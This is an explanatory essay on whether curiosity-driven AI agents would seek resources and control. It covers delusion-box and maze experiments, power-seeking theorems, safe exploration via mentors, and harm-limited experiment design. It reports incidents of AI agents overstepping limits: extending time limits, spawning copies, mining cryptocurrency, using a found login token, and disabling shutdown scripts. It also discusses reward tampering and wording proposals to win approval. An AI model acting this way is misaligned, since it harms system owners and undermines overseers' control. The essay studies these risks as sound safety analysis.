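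The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If the maximum reward is 1 and the agent expects 0.5 per step without the box, then by Ring and Orseau's argument it will start to use the box by the time it gives the box's existence a probability of 2/3. It can still see the world because it can leave its other observations unchanged, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose sight of the world because they have to replace what they see.

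Orseau explained to MIRI that the knowledge-seeking agent is different because it can't create new knowledge by manipulating its observations. It already knows what it is going to put there. If the robot programs the box to show heads, it learns nothing about the mystery coin from seeing heads. The box would also hide the real flips, which are the only way to learn about the coin.

This argument is persuasive, but Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent is about an idealized version that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

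Their agent also belongs to the older kind, which works only in deterministic environments. In a noisy world, it might watch television static forever, which Orseau conceded could be called self-delusion. The information-seeking agent avoids this problem.

However, the box can change only the agent's observations. In a trained system, a program would calculate information gain as a number and pass it to the agent as a reward. An agent that learned to overwrite this number could fake its knowledge as easily as the reward-seeking agent fakes its reward.

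### Tests in a maze

Aslanides tested approximations of these agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, later gave a shorter account with further results. Most tests took place in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agents could detect walls only in the four neighbouring squares. One square held a dispenser that rewarded an agent standing on it 75 percent of the time. At each step, the agents simulated 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times and measured how much of the maze the knowledge-seeking agents visited.

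In one test, a square near the corner produced random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents, which measured surprise in slightly different ways, got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

In the standard maze, the dispenser itself was a source of noise. A reward that arrives 75 percent of the time carries 0.81 bits of expected surprise per step, even for an agent that knows the odds. The researchers tried two kinds of world model:

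- In the first, the agent knew the layout of the maze and only had to find the dispenser. Once the entropy-seeking agents had found it, they stayed there for the surprise. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more.
- In the second, the agent also had to learn the layout and the odds of a reward. The information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it reached the dispenser by step 172 but kept exploring, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90 percent of the maze.

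In another of Aslanides's tests, the entropy-seeking agents collected more reward on average than an agent designed to maximize reward. He had no good explanation for this, although their attraction to the dispenser probably helped.

Aslanides also tested a counterpart of the delusion box on a reward-seeking agent. One square would change the agent so that everything it observed gave the maximum reward. The agent searched for the dispenser until it came within six steps of this square, then went straight to the square. After that, every action seemed equally good, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful.

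These results match the theory, but in a very simple world. The first model had only 100 hypotheses, one for each square, and the true one was always among them. The planner for one of the entropy-seeking agents also required an upper limit on surprise, which was set arbitrarily.

The random wandering suggests that a knowledge-seeking agent becomes aimless once its curiosity is satisfied. This may offer little reassurance about an agent in the real world, which would have vastly more to learn than the location of one dispenser and might never reach that point.

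### Curiosity in practice

Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning often add a curiosity bonus, a reward for exploring that doesn't depend on the task. Information gain usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so they use approximations. Hadi compares three of them in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, a report on an April 2026 talk by Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

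The simplest bonus is the agent's own prediction error. The agent learns a world model and gets a reward whenever the model fails to predict what happens next. An agent with this bonus beat early levels of a Mario game without any reward for its score.

But prediction error comes from noise as well as ignorance. The best forecast for a fair coin is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, so the bonus never runs out. Researchers call this the "noisy TV problem", and it is the practical version of the entropy-seeking agent's mistake. The bonus can also fail without outside noise. In one simulation, a swimming agent never approached a ball it could have played with, because twitching its joints in place was already hard enough to predict.

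A second method trains several world models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. This approximates information gain, which is also high when plausible hypotheses make different predictions. After enough flips of the fair coin, all the models predict about 0.5 and the reward disappears. The method works only if the models make different mistakes. If they all wrongly predict that a bridge is safe, the agent gets no reward for checking it.

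A third method, called learning progress, rewards the agent for changes in its prediction error. The agent again gets no reward from the fair coin in the long run, because its error stays at 0.25. It gets a bonus from the mystery coin only while it is learning which way the coin is biased.

Keller tested these methods against the behavior of larval zebrafish. Researchers hold the fish's head still in a virtual environment and disconnect the display from its tail movements, so that swimming appears to have no effect. The fish tries to swim, gives up, and after a while tries again.

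Simulated fish with any of the three bonuses settled into one behavior, such as swimming at full power throughout or staying passive. Keller's algorithm, 3M-Progress, first lets the fish swim freely and learn how its surroundings normally respond. During the experiment, it rewards the fish whenever the mismatch between expected and actual responses rises above or falls below its recent average. Fish trained this way showed the same alternation between effort and rest as real fish.

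The comparison measured how closely each method resembled an animal, not how much each agent learned. An information-seeking agent would have no reason to keep testing the display if it were certain the display would stay disconnected. But if the connection might return, the agent could learn something from each new attempt. In a changing world, even an agent that had once learned everything would have a reason to keep experimenting.

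## Does wanting knowledge lead to seeking resources and control?

A knowledge-seeking agent with many open questions would find telescopes, laboratories, computers and electricity useful. It would also need to keep running, because it learns nothing once someone switches it off. An agent that wants only knowledge may therefore pursue many of the same things as an agent that wants money or paperclips.

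The general argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a chess robot that resists being turned off because it can't play chess while off. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added better technology and greater intelligence to the list.

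The argument is easy to apply to knowledge. Suppose a robot has 1,000 coins, each of which lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. The robot starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty and has 1,000 seconds to reduce it. With one arm that makes one flip per second, it can flip every coin once and gain about 531 bits of information. If someone turns it off halfway through, it gains only about 266 bits. With ten arms, it can flip every coin ten times and gain about 997 bits.

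Extra equipment never lowers the amount an agent can expect to learn, because

Expected gain from A and B = expected gain from A + expected further gain from B

and the last term can't be negative. Computing power is a partial exception. The idealized agents of the theory draw every conclusion instantly, so they have no use for faster computers, but any real agent would.

People matter to this question because they can switch the agent off and they use the same electricity. Orseau and colleagues showed that the information-seeking agent avoids traps it cannot escape. For such an agent, being switched off is a trap. Ring and Orseau considered a world that can rewrite or delete an agent's program, and concluded that the threat of death would make a knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous".

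None of this applies to a system that only predicts. More data would also make Bengio and colleagues' predictor more accurate, but its training does not reward it for obtaining more data.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their environment has finitely many states, each with a fixed reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

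Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s) is the best total the agent can collect from s onward, and γ discounts later rewards. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway, where it must choose one of three rooms and stay there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

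The theorems also hold without random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways. Only 6 of these give the off state the highest reward, so a patient robot would stay on in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean that, whatever the rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

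A reward for information doesn't fit this framework directly. A room full of mystery coins gives the robot less reward as it learns about them, so the reward depends on the robot's past as well as on the room. One could treat every possible history of actions and observations as a separate state, and there would be finitely many states if the robot's lifetime is limited. But shuffling rewards among histories mostly produces goals that are unrelated to learning, so a result about most of those goals would imply little about curiosity.

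Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the general form of this objection, which is that an agent maximizes its own values, not shuffled versions of them. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which an AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has so many states that, by the theorem, most reward functions favour entering it. If the theorem predicted behavior, offering Dreamland would be an easy way to retire a dangerous AI. If a clever agent would see that all these states are much alike, the number of states is not a good guide to what it will do.

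A knowledge-seeker gains no information in the off state. Its expected information gain from staying on is never negative, and is positive whenever some observation could change its beliefs. An ideal knowledge-seeker therefore never has a reason to prefer being off. This argument doesn't require counting states.

It is less clear that real systems would behave this way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that later theorems extend the results to some non-optimal decision-makers and some learned goals, but also that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. A network trained with a curiosity bonus might learn habits that earn the bonus without valuing information.

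The theorems also do not establish how much power an agent would seek. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they have not yet formalized when this happens. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good reply to the claim that every capable AI would try to take over, but it is less reassuring about an agent that values only knowledge, which has no other values to restrain it.

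*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, an agent seeking knowledge might prefer a telescope or a microscope, depending on what it is uncertain about. He finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and an agent with that much power could have both instruments.

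### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. In July 2023, when his company xAI was new, he said that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He also called Earth vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes and replies to these remarks.

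Musk's idea has some truth to it. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot would tend not to smash a vase right away, because that would reduce its options. Thorstad cites a similar argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that an AI might lose options by disempowering people, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. An information-seeking agent would likewise have a reason not to destroy the only inhabited planet it knows of before studying it.

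But as Alexander points out, being interesting doesn't protect anyone from experiments. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or scan everyone and study simulations instead. It might also learn what it wanted to know about human happiness and move on to something else.

Some of Alexander's other examples depend on how the AI measures knowledge. He suggests that it might replace people with random noise, which is more complex, or empty the solar system to be sure of knowing everything in it. An entropy-seeking agent might choose the first plan and an agent that values certainty might choose the second, but neither plan would yield much information gain. His point about fruit flies also applies to information gain. If a harmful experiment would yield 10 bits and a harmless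 one 9, an information-seeking agent chooses the harmful one, because its formula contains no term for harm.

Alexander also doubts that developers could instil the right kind of curiosity. They can reward behavior that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behavior in training. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on LessWrong, says that instilling curiosity is about as hard as giving an AI human values. Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owners could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop, while an AI built to be curious above all would have no reason to obey.

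xAI has since had trouble with a related aim, which was to make its chatbot Grok truth-seeking. In 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations while under instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a critical account, adds that Musk described trying to fix Grok by changing its instructions and complained that the problem lay deeper, in the underlying model. The episode supports Alexander's doubts about training. It is not evidence about how a truly curious AI would treat people.

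### Does curiosity run out?

A better argument for the safety of knowledge-seekers is that they eventually run out of things to learn. An agent can always use more money, but the total information it can expect to gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty. If that uncertainty is finite, another laboratory will at some point be worth almost nothing to it.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called Inq that usually pursues reward but sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan chosen to be as informative as possible. The probability of such a step is proportional to the information Inq expects from the expedition, up to a cap. They prove that this probability tends to zero, because Inq has only a finite amount to learn.

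The amount is finite because of the prior Cohen and colleagues chose. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is K bits long, the prior gives it a weight proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), where ε is a small positive number. Including ε shifts enough weight to the simpler hypotheses to keep the total uncertainty finite.

Inq explores less over time because it also has rewards to pursue, but a pure knowledge-seeker has no other goal. Suppose its last open question is which way a biased coin leans, and nine of ten flips have landed heads. The odds that the coin favours heads are about 43 million to 1. Less than a millionth of a bit of uncertainty remains, and the next flip will yield about 0.00000006 bits on average. Stopping would yield nothing, so the agent flips the coin again, even if the flip uses a power station's entire output for a year. No finite number of flips brings the doubt to zero,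 so the agent will always prefer one more.

The limit on information therefore fails for the same reason as the utility ceiling in the pink car example. Both limit how much the agent can gain, but not the resources it will use to gain a little more.

Whether such an agent would hurry depends on how it values time. If it could run forever in complete safety, it would eventually learn as much about its coins with one arm as with ten, so it could wait. But if there were a small chance each year that someone would turn it off, it would have a reason to eliminate that chance. An agent with a deadline, or one that prefers to learn sooner, would also have a reason to gather equipment quickly.

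### Horizons, prices and lists

Designers could try to prevent this by limiting how far ahead the agent looks. The fixed final step in Leike and Hutter's definitions is one such limit. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, values only what it will know at one step in the distant future, which gives it plenty of time to gather resources first.

Suppose an agent learns 1 bit per hour, but could learn 10 bits per hour with a telescope that takes 100 hours to build. If it learns nothing during construction, building the telescope is worthwhile only if the agent looks more than about 111 hours ahead. An agent with a one-hour horizon would not build it. But if the agent could break into someone else's telescope in six minutes, doing so would be worthwhile over any horizon longer than seven minutes, so a one-hour horizon would not prevent it.

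Discounting the future limits resource-seeking less than a strict cutoff does. Bostrom concludes that an agent that discounts exponentially would keep sending out spacecraft to collect resources indefinitely, because the discount reduces the present cost and benefit of a future launch by the same proportion.

A price on resources works better. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes an agent that maximizes

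J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × (r − λ_O C_O − λ_E C_E − λ_C C_C − λ_M C_M) ]

where the sum runs over time steps t. The reward r is learning progress, measured by how much the agent's latest update improves its predictions of recent observations. The four costs C are for processing observations, acting, computing and maintaining memory, and each λ sets the price of one of them.

The same idea works for information gain. Suppose each flip of a mystery coin carries a penalty of 0.1 bits. The first flip provides 0.53 bits of information, so the agent makes it. It keeps flipping until one side leads by two. At that point only 0.095 bits of uncertainty remain, less than the penalty for another flip, so it stops. This takes about 2.4 flips on average.

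A penalty also makes the argument about running out of curiosity work. The agent can always avoid any penalty by doing nothing, so it never chooses a plan whose expected penalty exceeds its expected gain. Since the expected gain can't exceed the initial uncertainty, neither can the planned penalty. With 1 bit of uncertainty and a penalty of 0.1 bits per flip, the agent would never plan to make more than ten flips on average.

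For an agent that is uncertain about the whole world, however, this limit might be very high. The limit also reflects only the resource use and harms that the designers thought to include and can measure. If using its own computers counts against the agent but using other people's does not, the agent has a reason to use other people's. Harm to the subjects of its experiments is likewise ignored unless someone includes it.

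Designers could reward the agent only for answering a fixed list of questions, which would limit the uncertainty it has reason to reduce. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions contain at most 20 bits of information, and most instruments would be useless for finding them. But without a penalty for using resources, the agent would still try to remove the last fraction of a bit of uncertainty about each answer. Turner and colleagues mention Marvin Minsky's example of an AI that turns the planet into computers to prove a single conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis.

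Rewarding an agent for certainty creates a further danger when the question is about the future. An agent asked whether a bridge will still be standing next year could demolish the bridge to be certain of the answer.

The remedies work best together. An agent with a short list of questions about the past, a penalty for every resource it uses and a short time horizon would have little reason to seek more resources or control. It would also learn much less than the exploring agents that make knowledge-seeking attractive.

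### Welcoming the pressure to expand

Csaky includes prices in his formula to make agents efficient, not to restrain them. He agrees that curiosity creates pressure for "capability expansion", but considers this desirable. He thinks an agent whose learning is limited by its senses, memory or ability to act should remove whichever limit holds it back most, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. He also suggests that an agent aware of its limitations might be most curious about what would happen without them.

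One of Csaky's hypotheses is that an agent allowed to improve its own sensors, means of acting and communication will keep doing so until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. In an idealized limit where improvements remain worth making, it would reach the best possible connection to its environment. Csaky presents this limit as a conjecture, not a prediction about real systems. He proposes to test the hypothesis in small simulated worlds first, and would consider it refuted if agents never made clear improvements or made too many regardless of the drawbacks.

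Csaky is optimistic because he sees AI as part of a larger system of people and tools, so an AI that can see and do more makes its users more capable too. This is plausible for a tool with no aims of its own, such as a microscope, but Csaky's formula rewards the agent for its own learning progress and contains no term for what its users want. If the agent and its users both needed the same computers, the formula would give the agent no reason to share them beyond the price. He also thinks truly capable agents need to operate in the physical world instead of a computer sandbox, which would remove one of the usual safeguards. He acknowledges that giving an AI humanlike constraints does not automatically make it safe.

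Csaky and the critics of knowledge-seeking thus largely agree about what a curious agent would do, but disagree about whether people would still control the capabilities it gained.

### Research agents that overstepped

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself until someone intervened. In a third, it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

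A desire for knowledge isn't needed to explain these incidents, although they look like an early case of a researcher AI seeking resources. The system's task was to get experiments to finish, and changing the limit was an easy way to do that. An agent assigned to process invoices might have done the same. The other two incidents could have been simple programming mistakes.

Later agents took resources that were more clearly off limits. At the end of 2025, researchers at Alibaba reported that a coding agent called ROME had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found a Slack login token and used it to question an internal information bot from its user's account. During hacking exercises in 2026, Claude models also gained unauthorized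 access to real organizations' systems.

Agents have also resisted shutdown. Bengio and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which models working through simple problems sometimes disabled a script that was about to turn off their computer.

Only the Slack case was mainly about getting information, and there the model needed an answer for its task. The behavior in the shutdown tests and hacking exercises is also consistent with ordinary task completion. Mining cryptocurrency didn't help with the assigned task or satisfy any obvious curiosity, and the Alibaba researchers regarded it as a side effect of reinforcement learning. These cases support Omohundro's general claim that agents may take resources their designers never meant them to have, but they are not evidence that curiosity makes agents do so.

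A better test would be to see what an agent does after it finishes its task. An agent that took extra computing power only to finish an experiment should then stop using it. A knowledge-seeker would start another experiment. Similarly, in later maze tests by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, the information-seeking agent kept exploring after it had found the reward.

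## When does finding out become acting on the world?

Even an AI with no drive to explore may have to interfere with the world to learn about it, because it cannot answer some questions by observation alone. Most of these are about what causes what.

### Two coins that usually agree

Suppose X and Y are fair coins that agree on 90 percent of tosses. Perhaps X causes Y, so that Y copies X nine times in ten, or perhaps Y causes X in the same way. Both hypotheses predict two heads 45 percent of the time, two tails 45 percent of the time, and each of the two mixed results 5 percent of the time. Watching the tosses therefore gives 0 bits of information about which hypothesis is true, and an observer who starts out undecided between them will still be undecided after a million tosses.

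Now suppose an experimenter places X heads up by hand and looks at Y. If X causes Y, the probability that Y lands heads is 0.9. If Y causes X, moving X has no effect on Y, so the probability is 0.5. A match raises the probability that X causes Y from 0.5 to 0.64, and a mismatch lowers it to 0.17. If h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p, the expected information gain is

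h(0.7) − ½ h(0.9) − ½ h(0.5) = 0.88 − 0.23 − 0.50 = 0.15 bits

where 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The second trial yields about 0.12 bits, because less uncertainty remains. After 20 trials, an experimenter who picks the more probable hypothesis will be right about 98 percent of the time.

The coins might also agree because a hidden magnet turns both, or because someone is throwing away most of the records in which they disagree. If there is a magnet, setting X has no effect on Y, just as when Y causes X. The experimenter must also set Y and look at X to tell these two cases apart.

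Even experiments can't distinguish some causal models. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe one model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and another in which the reverse is true. Nobody can change the mass in kilograms without changing the mass in pounds, so nothing practical depends on which model is right.

### Can a passive system learn causes?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the Scientist AI predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no amount of data is enough to identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions.

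One commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues also assume this and exclude causal models in which a cause is dated later than its effect. If X always happens a second before Y, then Y can't cause X. But X and Y could still have a common cause, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. The post's author answered that time order wouldn't help much, and for many questions this is right.

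Records of past experiments are a better reply. If a laboratory notebook records that a technician set X to heads and Y then landed tails, a reader learns as much about the coins as the technician did, as long as the reader knows that the technician set X rather than just observing it. Scientist AI's training data would include medical studies and replicated measurements, so the predictor could learn from many interventions without making any.

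The same commenter pointed out that people are usually right when they describe causes, so an AI could also learn from their descriptions. The author objected that such a system would only index what people already know. That objection goes too far, because a system can combine experiments that nobody has considered together. If one trial shows that a drug lowers a hormone and another shows that lowering the hormone prevents a disease, the system can predict that the drug might prevent the disease. Someone would still have to test the prediction, because it could be wrong, for example if the drug has a second effect.

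*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can learn how to experiment from records alone. The researchers trained a network to imitate an expert program. In each five-variable system, the program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E. When the network then experimented on new systems in which E depended mainly on D, it found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. In a larger version, it correctly limited its experiments to the relevant variables, even when it had never seen experiments on that combination.

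However, the network had to intervene in the new systems, because watching them was not enough. The study therefore supports part of the objection, since someone has to run experiments to discover causal links that nobody has tested. It also shows that training a system on fixed data does not guarantee it will be passive in use, because a network trained this way can run experiments once someone connects it to a laboratory.

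People can run the experiments instead. If they add the results to the dataset for a later training run, the predictor can learn about new causes without acting, but someone must still choose which experiments to run.

### Measuring what an experiment can teach

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review a theory for making this choice. It scores each possible experiment by its expected information gain,

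EIG(ξ) = E[ log₂ p(y | θ, ξ) − log₂ p(y | ξ) ]

where

- ξ is the design of the experiment, such as "set X to heads and look at Y";
- θ is the unknown the experimenter wants to learn about, such as which coin causes the other;
- y is the outcome;
- p(y | θ, ξ) is the probability of the outcome for a given θ, and p(y | ξ) is its average over all possible values of θ;
- E averages over the possible values of θ and the outcomes they would produce.

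For the coins, this formula gives the 0.15 bits calculated above. The experimenter runs the design with the highest score, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and repeats with the new beliefs.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the same quantity from the logarithmic scoring rule, as the amount a forecaster can expect her score to improve after seeing the result. The formula measures only the quality of beliefs, but the design ξ is an action. A system that chooses ξ to maximize this quantity is therefore maximizing over actions, like the information-seeking agent. A human experimenter usually limits the effects by considering only a few designs and a single unknown.

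The calculation also depends on having the right hypotheses. Suppose a magnet controls both coins, but the experimenter considers only "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". She sets X again and again, sees no effect on Y, and becomes almost certain that Y causes X. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation depends on the model, and say that simpler rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate one.

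### What giving up choice costs

Suppose an alloy melts at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within one degree. She can heat a sample to 500 degrees, see whether it melts, and then test the middle of whichever half of the range contains the melting point. Each measurement halves the range, and 2^10 is 1,024, so ten measurements are enough.

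If someone else picks the temperatures at random, the engineer will need about 2,000 measurements to narrow the range to one degree, because after n measurements the closest measured temperatures above and below the melting point are on average about 2,000/n degrees apart. Most of these measurements are wasted. Once she has narrowed the range to 10 degrees, 99 out of 100 random temperatures fall outside it and don't narrow it further. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 chosen measurements can replace m random ones in this kind of problem.

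The saving is smaller in other problems. If the alloy were usable only within an unknown 10-degree window, the engineer would need about 100 tries to hit the window before she could start halving the range. Errors can also reduce the saving. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) describes a method that keeps the logarithmic saving only if the required precision is no finer than 16 times the error rate of the best possible rule.

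Choosing what to measure can affect the world very little or a great deal. In many applications, a program picks which of a million existing photographs a person should label, which affects little besides that person's work. Heating an alloy sample destroys at most the sample. But an AI could quickly find out how a city would respond to a power cut by causing one.

### Why thorough exploration ends badly

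Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Richens and colleagues made this assumption in their theorem about world models. Cohen and colleagues dropped it in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and asked what happens to agents that explore thoroughly.

Their main theorem is about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. Such an agent's expected reward must eventually approach the best available from its current position, in every environment that a computer program could describe. The standard is modest in one respect, because an agent that has permanently lost access to better outcomes can still meet it by doing as well as possible with what remains. The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal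 reward forever.

Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

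Suppose the agent often passes a lever that might destroy it. The proof works as follows:

1. Imagine that the agent pulls the lever n times and then never again.
2. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one until pull number n + 1 and then gives maximal reward forever. Nothing the agent observes can rule this environment out.
3. The agent must perform well in this environment too. But if it never pulls the lever again, it will miss the maximal reward every time it passes.
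4. The agent must therefore pull the lever again. This is true for every n, so it pulls the lever infinitely often.
5. If each pull has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 pulls is about 0.005 percent, and this chance tends to zero as the pulls continue.

The same reasoning applies to harm that the agent does to others. If it keeps getting opportunities to poison a reservoir, it will eventually do so, even without any wish to hurt anyone, because it can never rule out that this would lead to heaven. A similar result holds for agents that meet a weaker standard, in which performance only has to approach the optimum on average.

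The theorem gives no timetable, and no real system is guaranteed to perform well in every computable environment. AIXI, the idealized reward-seeking agent, doesn't have this guarantee either, and Cohen and colleagues consider its tendency to stop exploring reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never found out. Designers who want a safe agent have to accept that it will leave some such questions unanswered, or answer them without trying everything itself.

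### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploration to a mentor, such as a person. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs.

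Mentee provably performs at least as well as its mentor eventually, provided it discounts the distant future heavily enough. The probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor also tends to zero, like Inq's probability of exploring, so a human mentor would have less and less to do.

The researchers tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 maze like the ones Aslanides used, but with traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor. It also outperformed three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

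Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee has no safety guarantee when it acts for itself. It might wrongly conclude that an unfamiliar square is harmless and walk into a trap. Whenever the mentor isn't in control, Mentee is also a maximizer, so it will exploit errors in its own reward estimates. An agent with a mild decision rule could also leave exploration to a mentor, but the proof would not cover that agent.

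### Keeping experiments mild

Designers have other ways to limit experiments. Suppose an AI has to find a leak in a town's water pipes by closing valves and watching how the pressure changes.

The town could give the AI a fixed menu of valves it may close. If every experiment on the menu is acceptable, the AI can safely pick the most informative one. But the AI could then search over combinations of valves. Thirty valves can be open or closed in about a billion ways, and closing two valves that are each harmless to close alone might cut off the hospital. The menu would have to list whole experiments rather than single valves, including their order and duration, and the AI could learn only what those experiments reveal.

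Trying each experiment in a simulation first would catch many dangerous combinations. But a simulation contains only what its builders know, so it can't show where the real leak is or reveal a pipe missing from the town's maps. An intensive search for experiments that look safe in the simulator will also tend to find ones that the simulator wrongly shows as safe, just as planners exploit errors in a learned world model. The AI must keep track of which actions are simulated and which are real. Claude models failed to do this in the hacking exercises of 2026.

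One approach that Cohen and colleagues list is to take only actions that probably allow a return to the current state. An agent can reopen a closed valve, but a dialysis patient who needed the water might already have come to harm. A search for informative experiments will therefore most strongly favor experiments that affect whatever the definition of "the same state" leaves out. Small risks also accumulate. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being reversible, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of 50 steps is not.

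Human approval protects people only if they understand what they approve. If training rewards the AI for every approved experiment, it may learn to word its proposals to win approval, for example by not mentioning the hospital. Cohen and colleagues say that a mentor who could recognize and block every risky action would be better than Mentee, because she would interfere less. But in complicated settings, an AI might propose a dangerous sequence of valve closures that would never have occurred to an engineer, and she might approve it without seeing the danger. Letting people choose the experiments can therefore be safer than having them approve the AI's choices.

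The AI could also maximize information gain under a harm limit:

maximize EIG(ξ) subject to P(harm | do(ξ)) ≤ α

Safety then depends on the accuracy of the harm estimate. Suppose the AI can choose among a million experiments, of which 100 are harmful. Large interventions often have both the clearest results and the worst side effects, so suppose each harmful experiment yields 10 bits and each harmless one yields 1 bit. If a check independently catches each harmful experiment with a probability of 99 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. In that case, an AI that maximizes information gain would choose a harmful experiment. If the AI instead picked at random among the experiments that passed the check, with probability proportional to their information gain, its chance of choosing a harmful one would be only about 1 in 100,000, but it would nearly always learn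 1 bit instead of 10.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes this kind of sampling for Scientist AI. To train a generator of experiments, the system repeatedly picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from the posterior and predicts an outcome as if the theory were true. The difference of logarithms in the formula for expected information gain indicates how informative that outcome would be. All of this happens inside the model, so the system can learn which experiments are informative without running any. The trained generator is more likely to propose experiments with higher information gain. A guardrail removes the dangerous ones, and people perform or simulate the rest.

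The AI might also tamper with the source of its information, for example by altering its own code or the equipment. To prevent this, the proposal would exclude such actions from the experiment's scope and have the AI plan as if its own computer were outside the world it is studying. This keeps tampering out of the plans, but it also hides any real effects the experiment might have on the computer.

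### AI-run laboratories

In May 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse presented Robin, an AI system that proposed an existing glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested the hypotheses and experiments and analyzed the data, but people did the laboratory work.

In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which they connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where robots did most of the lab work, and gave it the goal of lowering the cost of making proteins without living cells. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system designed and ran the experiments, analyzed the results and formed new hypotheses. It reduced the cost per gram of protein by 40 percent compared with the best earlier method, and increased the amount of protein per liter by 27 percent.

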